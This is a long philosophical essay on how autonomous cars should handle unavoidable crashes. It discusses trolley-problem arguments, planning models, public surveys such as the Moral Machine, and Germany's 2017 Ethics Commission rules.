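The early crashes of automated cars made questions of responsibility unavoidable. When an experimental Google car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to make its software better at predicting how buses move. Tesla denied all responsibility for the death of a driver who was using its autopilot that year. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber offered her family a settlement. Nyholm reports that many commentators thought neither Tesla nor Uber had taken proper responsibility for the deaths.

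The teacher has a point, since pushing the man does not become right in a country that would not prosecute you. But responsibility affects a policy in ways it does not affect the bystander's choice. A manufacturer has duties to its customers and to the people its cars pass. It also lacks the excuse of a driver who panics and swerves into a pedestrian with less than a second to react, because it chose the same manoeuvre in advance.

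A company's responsibility is less clear when nobody chose the manoeuvre. Roff thinks that people who build a learning system have at best a "mediated and distanced" responsibility for its behaviour, because it acts far away from them in situations they could not foresee. That seems too lenient. Uber decided that its car was ready for the street where it hit Herzberg, even though its engineers did not decide that the car should hit her. A developer can be responsible for how it trained and tested a car, and for where it let the car drive, even if it did not foresee the particular crash.

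### What people would agree to beforehand

When a company or regulator chooses a policy, nobody knows who its victims will be, so perhaps the right policy is the one that everybody would accept at that point. Kamm raised this possibility for a town with the case of the self-driving ambulance, and Gogoll and Müller apply it to private cars. Hübner and White set out their argument in two stages.

It starts by supposing that owners may choose how their own cars behave, which Gogoll and Müller call a personal ethics setting. There are two options. A car can protect its occupants above all else, or it can minimise harm to everyone. The figures below are invented, and show your yearly risk of dying in a crash, in chances per million:

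| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises harm** | 4 | 7 |
| **Your car protects you** | 3 | 6 |

Whatever the other owners do, you are safer if your car protects you. The same is true for them, so everybody ends up with a risk of 6 when they could all have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. Many generous people would accept a car that minimises harm if others did the same, but they do not want selfish owners to take advantage of them, so they gradually switch to cars that protect their owners too. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should impose one setting on everybody.

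In the second stage, they argue that the setting should be harm minimisation, which self-interested people would choose if they did not know their place in a future crash, just as the six people preferred a car that swerves.

The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument for having a common rule, but not for this particular one. Any rule that brought everybody's risk below 6 would be an improvement, and requiring cars to brake and stay in their lane might do that. Pedestrians also have no setting to choose, and they could object to car owners picking settings at their expense even if the owners were content with their own risks.

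The second stage relies on people not knowing their future positions. As Hübner and White explain, Harsanyi required people to ignore their own positions because he wanted a fair choice. Gogoll and Müller instead treat the ignorance as a fact, but people know quite a lot about where they will be. A bicycle courier knows that she will mostly be outside the cars she encounters. A man who drives to work alone knows that a car minimising harm will count him as one person against a minibus with eight. These two have reason to want different rules. Gogoll and Müller could ask them to forget what they know, but that would add a moral premise to an argument that was supposed to rest on self-interest alone.

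Hübner and White's main objection drew on the survival lottery for organs, which almost everyone refuses although the same reasoning supports it. Part of the horror may come from things that have no parallel on the road, such as waiting for one's number to come up, but the example still shows that better odds are not always enough to win agreement. Hübner and White also suggest that a self-interested person might turn down better odds because she wants to be sure that no car will ever target her in certain places, such as at a café table. It would be rational to give up a little overall safety for this assurance if she values it enough, although it is hard to say how much people value it.

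*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings, arguing that either would cause serious moral damage by programming cars to choose one human life over another. But a car with no ethics setting will still hit someone when a crash is unavoidable. There may be good reasons to require every car to work this way, but a regulator that did so would still be choosing a mandatory rule, one that forbids comparing lives and lets the car's ordinary controls determine who is harmed.

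### How the crash came about

Allen Wood complained that the real moral issue in trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. In a passage that Nyholm quotes, he adds that there is "nearly always something wrong" with looking at such a choice only as one death or five. This is not much use to the bystander, who cannot go back and repair the brakes, but a regulator can act on it in advance. Roff lists Wood's suggestions, which include safer trolleys, switches that passers-by cannot get at, and signs that keep people off the tracks. For cars, the equivalent might be a lower speed past a queue outside a school, which would have done more for the child in Santa Monica than any rule about whom to hit. *Ethical Crashing and Safety Requirements of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly proposes that philosophers should spend less effort on crashes and more on the safety requirements cars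 should have to meet.

Wood's complaint is therefore much stronger against a policy than against a single act. But some crashes will happen however careful everyone is, so engineers still have to decide how the vehicle should respond. Wood's view that it is often indeterminate what the agent should do gives them no rule to program.

Preventing crashes can also leave some people worse off. Roff mentions suggestions that cities might need overpasses, or even electric fences, to stop pedestrians from crossing at street level in front of autonomous vehicles. Fewer people would get run over, but people on foot would have to walk further so that people in cars could keep moving. Deciding whether that is fair is similar to deciding how close a car may pass to a cyclist.

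### A moral question or a political one

Himmelreich objects that trolley cases invite a moral answer when we need a political one. People disagree about which moral principles are true, so a policy derived from any one of them is unlikely to gain broad acceptance. In a passage that Keeling quotes, Himmelreich says we need "a kind of compromise to overcome disagreements over issues of value".

Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument. He accepts that a policy needs broad acceptance but denies that moral arguments would prevent it. The case for criminalizing theft and murder rests partly on moral arguments, and hardly anyone rejects those laws for that reason. Acceptance is also not sufficient, because if society as a whole preferred cars to follow an immoral principle, the principle's immorality would still be a reason against building them that way.

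The comparison with murder is only partly convincing. People with very different moral theories agree that murder is wrong, so the law doesn't have to choose between their theories. There is no similar agreement about whether a car should protect its passenger or the larger group, and Himmelreich is worried about this kind of disagreement.

But Keeling is right that we cannot simply read a policy off people's preferences. In the theory of social choice, a procedure takes everybody's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for the whole society. Suppose that the public divides into three equal groups:

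| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Protect passengers | Fewest deaths | Brake in lane |
| Group 2 | Fewest deaths | Brake in lane | Protect passengers |
| Group 3 | Brake in lane | Protect passengers | Fewest deaths |

Two thirds of the public prefer protecting passengers to minimizing deaths, two thirds prefer minimizing deaths to braking in the lane, and two thirds prefer braking in the lane to protecting passengers. Whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another. If the government holds a series of votes between two options at a time, the result depends on which pair comes first.

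A political process therefore needs something besides a count of preferences, such as argument. A citizen who favours minimising deaths may change her mind on learning that her principle would also let the surgeon in Transplant operate. Keeling and Himmelreich are closer than they first appear, since Keeling allows that the problem has a social choice element and Himmelreich accepts that trolley cases are good for teaching and for prompting reflection. Trolley cases can give people reasons to offer one another, but finding the best principle does not give a philosopher the authority to impose it.

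### What engineers of a learned system decide

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends argue that both sides in the trolley debate have misunderstood what happens after a society settles on a policy. Both sides, they say, imagine that an engineer looks at a crash, decides what the car should do and programs it to do that.

With a traditional algorithm this is roughly right, because a programmer writes each step. In machine learning, a programmer instead supplies examples, with information about which outputs are desirable, and the learning algorithm produces another algorithm that should also give good outputs in situations outside the examples. Basl and Behrends compare this with training a dog. You cannot wire a dog's brain to make it sit on command, but you can lift a treat over its nose, reward it when it sits, and repeat this until it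 sits on the command alone.

Engineers of such a system therefore have to decide what to train it on. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about what share of the training examples should be unavoidable accidents. One wants none, because such accidents are very rare and practising them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. The other wants half, because it is so important that the car does the right thing in these accidents.

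Suppose they agree, after thinking about Switch, that they should save as many lives as possible. Some invented figures show why this does not settle the argument in favour of practising accidents:

| | No accident scenes | Many accident scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year in ordinary driving | 500 | 525 |
| Dilemmas per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average deaths in each dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Total deaths per year | 530 | 535 |

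The principle favours leaving the accident scenes out of training. A car trained this way may sometimes drive into five people when it could have hit one, which is the opposite of what most people would do in Switch. Basl and Behrends say that programmers who chose this would be applying the lesson of the trolley case correctly, because they are choosing a policy for every situation the car will meet.

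This is a strong argument against applying verdicts from trolley cases to autonomous vehicles. It does not count against applying principles from those cases, and the programmers needed a principle to reach their decision. *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* (Behrends and Basl 2022) concludes only that trolley cases are not "immediately useful" for moral questions about these cars.

The example also depends on a trade-off that may not exist. Practice at avoiding imaginary crashes might make a car better at avoiding real ones, in which case the first programmer's reasons would support the second programmer's choice. Only testing can show whether a given system improves in this way. The principle in the example also concerns total deaths. If the trolley cases instead support a constraint, such as a rule against using an occupied car as a cushion, a lower death toll elsewhere does not obviously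 excuse a team that knows its cars would break that rule.

### Planning with incomplete information

Roff reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of planning. A car makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it will see and be able to do next, and it never knows the full state of the road. Roff thinks that the most likely model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these parts:

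- **States** are the ways the world might be. For example, there may or may not be a child behind a parked van.
- **Actions** are what the car can do, such as slowing down.
- **Observations** are sensor readings, which give incomplete evidence about the state.
- **Rewards** are numbers for how good or bad it is to take an action in a state.

The car's belief, *b*, is the probability it gives to each state after everything it has observed. A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that selects an action for every belief. The value function says how much reward the car can expect if it starts from belief *b* and follows the policy from then on:

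V(*b*) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

Suppose one parked van in 10,000 hides a child who is about to run into the road. The car's sensors report movement 60% of the time when there is such a child and 3% of the time when there isn't. A report of movement raises the probability of a child from 0.01% to about 0.2%, and a report of no movement lowers it to about 0.004%. Slowing down adds one unit of delay and reduces the chance of hitting a child who runs out from 10% to 1%.

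If we look only at this step, slowing for a van when the sensors report no movement is worthwhile if the penalty for hitting a child is above about 269,000 units. When they report movement, a penalty of about 5,600 is enough. So a car with a penalty of 50,000 slows only when it detects movement, while a car with a penalty of 300,000 slows for every parked van. Whoever chooses the penalty makes a moral decision that affects children on every street with parked vans, most of whom will never be involved in a dilemma.

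Roff is right that the important choices often come before the moment trolley cases describe. But a series of decisions can still end in a state where every action will hurt someone, and the rewards then determine which action the car takes. Roff says of such cases that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". This is true, and it seems a reason to think harder about the right answer.

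Roff also argues that the problem disappears whichever moral theory we choose. If cars should respect rights, they may not kill anyone, whatever the numbers, and if they should produce the best results, the numbers decide. But the trolley problem is about how to reconcile the belief that people have rights against being killed with the belief that someone may turn the trolley. Foot and Kamm, who invented the puzzle, hold both beliefs.

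### Where a moral priority could enter

In 2018, Roff expected developers to make more use of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). POMDPs describe the problem a car faces better than they describe the software in many cars today. Solving them exactly takes too much computing in complicated situations, so engineers use approximations. Many systems in 2025 and 2026 learn much of their driving by imitation.

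In imitation learning, a neural network learns from recordings of human driving to predict the path the driver took. Some developers train separate networks for perception, prediction and planning, while others train one large network to go from sensor data to a path. They may then improve it with reinforcement learning in a simulator. Some also add a separate program that checks each proposed path and can reject it.

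Recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any dilemmas, so a network trained only by imitation has few examples to learn from. Roff points out that a car would need to practise such cases hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times, but a car would have to practise crashes involving pedestrians in a simulator. Its training would then depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

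A moral priority can enter such a system at several points, whether or not anyone intends it:

| Where | What developers decide | A possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which scenes to include, and how often | A car trained on few wheelchair users may be worse at avoiding them |
| Rewards | What counts as good or bad driving | With one fixed penalty for any collision, hitting five people is no worse than hitting one |
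| Cost weights | How the planner trades one risk against another | A high weight on passengers moves risk onto cyclists |
| Safety check | Which paths the car must reject | A ban on occupied pavements protects people there even if more people die |
| Test scenarios | Which failures delay a release | Nobody finds out what the car does when its brakes fail |

Hölzer describes how an unfair priority can go unnoticed. Developers can give rare cases more weight in training, which helps groups that seldom appear in the data. But unless they also measure results separately, for example by skin tone or body size, they can miss poor performance for one group when the average is good. Trolley cases would not reveal this problem, because the people on the tracks are always perfectly visible.

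### Can a learned system follow a moral principle?

Himmelreich worries that trolley cases suit a "top-down" design, in which programmers write explicit principles for the machine to follow, while neural networks learn "bottom-up" and contain no such rules. Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument and concedes that it is decisive against crash algorithms such as Leben's.

He replies that principles can still guide the car's designers, in a process called value-sensitive design. He gives Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm as an example of what philosophers could contribute.

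Keeling does not say how a design team would use Kamm's principle. One way would be to simulate pairs of crashes in which one person dies and several live. In one crash of each pair, the death is a side effect of the car's escape, and in the other, the car escapes only by running into that person's vehicle. If the car treats the two alike, the team can change the rewards or add a safety check that rejects the second kind of path. The network can learn to follow the principle without containing a statement of it. The safety check would be an explicit rule, so a car can combine top-down and bottom-up design.

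Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argued in a 2025 article that the regulation of automated vehicles "needs to speak to code, not to humans". Hölzer, who quotes the article, says that anyone who wants to approve a car that keeps learning from its experience in traffic would have to test it at length against "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior", and that nobody has yet found such a definition.

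A rule written for people can leave a lot unsaid. "Do not drive onto the pavement if someone is there" is clear enough to a human driver, but a car has only a probability that someone is there. A rule for code might forbid the car from steering onto a pavement if it estimates more than a 1% chance that someone is there. Engineers can test that in a simulator. If the car obeys the rule in all of 3,000 varied and realistic crashes, its true failure rate in crashes like those is probably below one in 1,000.

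A car can follow such a precise rule and still hit people if it underestimates the risk. If its software overestimates the accuracy of its sensors, it may calculate a 0.5% chance of hitting someone when the true figure is 5%. The regulator would therefore have to test the car's estimates as well as its steering. Someone would also have to justify the 1% figure, which comes from neither the trolley cases nor the code.

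## Surveys of public judgments about dilemma cases

If engineers cannot take a policy directly from a trolley case, they might ask the people the policy will affect. Psychologists began surveying the public about vehicle dilemmas in 2015. These researchers count people's verdicts rather than using them to test a principle, as philosophers do, and some hope the totals can guide regulation.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

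Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants all lived in the US, and each earned 25 cents. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They then rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85.

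The number of lives at stake strongly affected participants' judgments. In the second survey, approval of sacrificing the passenger rose as the car could save more lives, but only 23% approved when it would save a single pedestrian. Most participants therefore did not share Kauppinen's view that, other things being equal, the passenger should bear more of the risk because he chose to use a car.

The later surveys asked about buying as well as morality. In the third, participants imagined riding in the car, some of them with a family member. Even those who imagined a relative beside them rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car programmed to do so, on a scale up to 100, their median answer was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different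 programs. They gave the self-sacrificing program a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, and 33 for their own.

On average, participants opposed legally enforcing the sacrifice, even when it would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths, because people would delay buying cars that are safer overall.

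The moral judgments in these surveys are better evidence than the buying intentions, and the ratings of 59 and 21 are not sales forecasts. Participants said whether they would buy the regulated car right after imagining it killing them. A real customer would face a tiny change in an already small risk, and someone who orders a driverless taxi doesn't choose its program. Bonnefon and colleagues also say that the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last, though the danger they describe is possible.

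### Forty million decisions

Edmond Awad and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, then built the Moral Machine, a public website. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), they argue that simple principles such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics cannot solve these dilemmas, so people need to agree on the principles cars should follow.

Each visitor judged 13 dilemmas. In a typical one, a car would kill a child if it stayed on course and two women if it swerved, and the visitor had to pick one outcome. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

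*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the results for all nine factors that the researchers varied. Each result is the difference between two probabilities, such as the probability that people spare the young minus the probability that they spare the old. If a picture sets one group against the other, the two probabilities add to 1, so a difference of 0.49 means that people spared the young about 75% of the time.

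| Preference | Difference in probability | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| High social status over low | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

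The last row, on whether the car stayed on course or swerved, is the most relevant to the trolley problem. People gave this factor very little weight, which fits the usual verdict on Switch. None of the nine factors concerned using someone as a means, so the answers are not evidence about Footbridge.

Because the pictures often changed several features at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the average effect of each feature across many random combinations. These averages can hide how the effect of one feature depends on another. People might strongly favour a child over a pensioner when both are crossing legally, but hardly at all when the child has run out against a red light. An engineer who gave youth the same fixed weight in both situations would commit Kagan's additive fallacy.

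Awad and colleagues also sorted countries into three clusters: Western (North America and many European countries), Eastern (many Far Eastern countries), and Southern (Latin America and countries with French influence). People in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young. People in countries with more economic inequality tended to show a stronger preference for sparing those of high status. The researchers concluded that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of such differences.

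These clusters describe visitors to a website, who were not a representative sample. Hölzer points out that there is no African cluster because too few people in Africa took part. He also asks whether manufacturers would have to make a different version of the car for each country. This would be possible, since manufacturers already have to comply with different traffic laws in different countries, but whose life a car protected would then depend on the country it was in.

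### When people may refuse to choose

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what difference this makes by randomly dividing 2,352 people in the US and the UK into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between cars that kill men to save women and cars that kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

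When respondents had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose to save women. When they were also given the option of treating both equally, 97.9% chose it. Adding that option had a similar effect on choices about social status. According to Hölzer, the share who would save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority. If gender is the only difference between two victims, someone who barely cares about it may still use it to pick one. In the Moral Machine, where the victims also differed in other ways, respondents favored women by only about 56% to 44%. This split doesn't measure whether people want cars to consider gender at all.

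Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias. They add that this would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. Hölzer reports a similar point from Bonnefon, who said his team included social status in the Moral Machine partly to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy.

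In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the third option was the only one that did not mention killing. They argue that fewer people would have chosen it if it had been described, just as accurately, as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was for cars to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues note that for half of the questions, support for the third option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. A majority (53.1%) also wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

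Awad and colleagues also had unpublished evidence. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could move a slider for each factor, setting it to the middle if they thought the factor should not count. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the preferences for saving more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians remained strong. Only the preference for saving people of high status was replaced by a preference for equal treatment.

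This is a large body of evidence, but the sliders started where each person's earlier choices had put them, not in the middle, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. Moving a slider slightly is also much easier for people than admitting that their last 13 answers rested on something irrelevant.

### What 81.6% of people chose

The most important result from Bigman and Gray's second study is the one that concerns the central question in Switch. Participants could choose to save more lives, save fewer, or treat people equally regardless of numbers, and 81.6% chose one answer and 17.9% another. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, report that the 81.6% wanted to save more lives, and they suggest that this preference may be their book's most important finding. Hölzer reads the supplementary table as showing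 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives, which he thinks would undermine a central part of their argument.

Paulo and Kirchmair are almost certainly right. In the first study, 60.0% wanted to save more lives and 39.7% chose equal treatment. If Hölzer were right, support for saving more lives would have fallen from 60.0% to 17.9% in the second study. Bigman and Gray could hardly have overlooked such a drop, yet they call lawfulness the "only substantial departure from study 1".

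The pattern that Awad and colleagues found in the two tables also fits Paulo and Kirchmair's reading. The new wording made the third option less popular. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% is about 22 points, within their range of 16 to 27, whereas Hölzer's reading requires a rise of about 42 points. Bigman and Gray have put the raw data online, so readers can check this.

The first study's 39.7% is hard to interpret because someone who believes that every life counts equally has a good reason to save five people instead of one, and might have chosen "treat equally" for that reason. The change of wording may have led some of these people to choose the option they had originally meant.

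### Ignoring age does not tell a car where to steer

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that earlier researchers conflated impartiality with decision rules under the name of equality. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons for a choice. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender doesn't determine which one it hits. That takes a decision rule, such as choosing at random, alternating between the options or staying on course.

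In one study, 102 people responded to three dilemmas about a car with faulty brakes: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. They saw each dilemma three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option each time. When each rule was offered, people chose staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

This small study gives some support to programming cars to stay in their lane, but every dilemma in it set one life against one, so it does not show that people would want a car to stay on course and kill five. The paper also describes a car that will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight on, but only one of them if it swerves either way. Staying on course would be impartial but would cause an avoidable death, so the paper suggests combining two rules, in which the car first saves as many people as possible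 and then chooses at random whom to save.

Their result for age was a surprise, because most people preferred saving the child to any of the impartial rules. Opinion on this question has now varied widely with the method:

| Survey | Third option | Save the young | Treat both alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moral Machine experiment* | None | About 75% | – |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | None | 96.1% | – |
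| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat lives equally | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering age | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | A stated impartial rule | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Some of this variation may come from the samples, which differed greatly in size and kind. But the first study's two groups came from the same pool of people at the same time, so their answers differed because of the question. Königs distrusts judgments about vehicle dilemmas on more general grounds, and these figures support his distrust of judgments about age. They give less support for distrusting judgments about numbers, since a majority favored saving more lives in every version.

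### From answers to conduct

People who answer a survey know that nobody will be hurt. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared such answers with a choice that participants believed was real. In the lab, each participant faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A painful but nonlethal electric shock was about to hit the five, and the participant had 20 seconds to press a button that would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock.

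Of the participants who faced the actual cages, 84% pressed the button. Of those who only read about the situation, 66% said they would. All participants had also answered traditional trolley-style dilemmas. Their answers did not predict who pressed the real button, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, so the experiment does not show what anyone would do beside a railway track. It is still a reason not to treat an answer about an imagined emergency as a forecast of behaviour. This applies most directly to Bonnefon and colleagues' questions about buying, since buying is a behaviour. It matters less for their question about the most moral program, because a citizen who thinks that cars should minimise casualties has a view about policy, and would not have to change it after freezing in an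 emergency.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) used virtual reality to get closer to driving. Participants steered a simulated car towards two obstacles, drawn from objects, animals and humans, and chose which one to hit. A model that placed every obstacle on a single scale of value described most of the choices well. Choices became less consistent when participants had very little time, which the researchers took as an argument for making such decisions in advance.

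That seems right, and if people choose less consistently in a hurry, designers have little reason to make cars imitate the drivers' hurried choices. The headset makes the street look more real, but each driver still knew that a collision was coming, could see both victims and had only two options.

Another approach is to study the decisions drivers make every day. Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University and colleagues tested a method for doing this on philosophers and hope to use the findings to train the AI in driverless cars, according to NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* (2025). Dubljević says that accidents often come from low-stakes decisions, such as driving slightly too fast (AlphaGalileo, *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*). People have plenty of experience with these decisions, so their judgments about them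 may be more reliable than judgments about choosing between a doctor and a homeless person. The philosophers' judgments are still opinions, however, and someone would have to check that cars trained on them drive more safely.

### Why public opinion might count

Awad and colleagues mainly want to know what the public will accept. They say that some deaths in self-driving cars are inevitable but that deaths that outrage people and "derail the industry" are not, so it is worth finding out beforehand which decisions would cause outrage. De Freitas and Cikara measured outrage more directly and, as Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman report, found that people were angrier about cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than about cars that chose at random, even when the victims did not belong to the group participants favoured.

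This argument assumes that people have fairly settled preferences, but Awad and colleagues admit that the surveys may be picking up "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". The argument also assumes that outrage will depend on whom a car chooses to harm, but critics faulted Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death even though its car had not chosen her over anybody else.

The democratic argument is stronger. Citizens will share the roads with these cars and bear the risks, so they should have a say in the rules. Bonnefon defends the Moral Machine on these grounds. He thinks it unfortunate when citizens cannot voice their preferences, especially if the experts disagree, though he does not think a poll can settle what cars ought to do. Paulo and Kirchmair add that morality is found neither solely in the "ivory tower" of ethical theorizing nor simply in what most laypeople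 think.

Paulo and Kirchmair combine public judgments with ethical theory using collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane proposed in 2021. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we should adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together, but it takes the judgments from the public. Researchers first screen out preferences that seem to result from bias or a badly designed study, then compare the rest with ethical theories that philosophers take seriously. A policy is better supported the more closely it agrees with both. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

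Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair use the human right to equality to conclude that cars should ignore age, because neither public opinion nor ethical theory settles the question. Survey results on age conflict. Utilitarians would tend to save the young, who have more years ahead of them, while Kantians would forbid any distinction based on personal features.

The conclusion is sensible, but the method contributes less to it than it appears to. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair seem to add opinion and theory together, whereas in Rawls's method each can correct the other. He also suspects that the appeal to human rights may only repeat a reason the Kantian has already given.

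Using rights only to break ties has a further problem. Suppose 95% of people wanted cars to kill the old first, and most of the theories supported this. There would be no tie, so the right to equality would not be considered, even though this is when old people would need it most. Rights would protect them better if they excluded some policies before anyone counted opinions. Paulo and Kirchmair worry about preferences that violate human rights, so they could probably accept this change.

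The method works better for the number of lives saved, because public support for saving more lives is more consistent. But people's answers to a general question about saving many lives or few don't show whether they think a car should drive onto a pavement to save five jaywalkers, and Lawlor's examples suggest that many of them would hesitate.

### Harris, JafariNaimi and Wright

John Harris, who devised the survival lottery thought experiment, rejects such surveys altogether. In his 2020 article "The Immoral Machine", which Paulo and colleagues discuss at length, he compares them to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people whether they would like it to be. He says public morality has developed slowly through history, art, literature and personal experience, whereas the Moral Machine collects thoughtless answers from people who might as well be playing a computer game.

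Harris also accuses its designers of ignoring the law. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to save themselves and a third man. More than a century later, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after a long and careful hearing. He thinks it is absurdly naive to settle such questions in advance for every car.

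Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change and that a democratic legislature may listen to the public when changing them. They also point out that the sailors and the judges each faced one emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule for future crashes. This difference weakens the comparison, but the judges' care is still a fair standard for the regulator, who has more time than they did.

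Harris's main premise, that a majority can be wrong about morality, is true, and it means that a survey cannot prove a policy right. Surveys can still be useful, because a government also needs to know whether people understand a policy, what they object to and whether they will obey it. Harris's contrast between informed and uninformed judgment is also less secure than he assumes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who study philosophers' judgments, have found no level of expertise that removes the influence of wording and case order. Philosophers do have arguments to offer, though, which the Moral Machine does not give its visitors.

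JafariNaimi objects to the question itself, in a 2018 article whose subtitle says that self-driving cars "must not be programmed to kill". On this view, real situations are uncertain and particular, and a survey that begins with two groups of victims assumes that somebody will die and that the only question is who. Like Wood's complaint about trolley cases, this is a good reason to ask the public about preventing crashes as well, which Bigman and Gray did not do even with their third option, but not a reason to ignore people's answers about crashes that still happen.

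In a 2019 paper inspired by Kant, Ava Thomas Wright argues that in a society of equals, no individual or group may decide on its own how to resolve moral conflicts for everyone else; only public institutions to which everyone could consent may do that. If this is right, a manufacturer can't justify its program by citing the preferences of 2.3 million survey respondents or the views of its own ethics department.

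Wright's premise is hard to deny when a car endangers people who never agreed to its program. It also explains what is wrong with letting a majority vote directly on whom cars should kill. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, 70% of a population is elderly and votes for cars that save the elderly at the expense of the young. The result would reflect who was in the majority and give the young no reason to accept it. But public institutions often consult opinion, and nothing in Wright's argument rules out a parliament reading these surveys. Its members would need to check how the researchers worded the questions, since the wording can turn a minority view about age into a majority view.

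## What laws, official guidance and manufacturers have settled

Governments have made rules for autonomous vehicles without agreement among the public or philosophers on how the vehicles should handle crashes. Germany published rules on unavoidable crashes in 2017 and put some of them into law in 2021. The European Union adopted its own rules in 2022, and a United Nations forum approved worldwide rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. Only some of these texts deal with dilemmas.

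### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) first met in September 2016. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. Their 20 rules are only advice. Three of them concern crashes that a car cannot avoid:

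- **Rule 7:** Protecting human life comes first, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** A genuine choice between one life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- **Rule 9:** A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

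Rule 9 seems to forbid counting victims and then allow it. The commission's explanation starts from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save other people, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission argues that a programmer, however, does not yet know who the victims will be, and that a rule that reduces everyone's risk is in the interests even of people who later die under it. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

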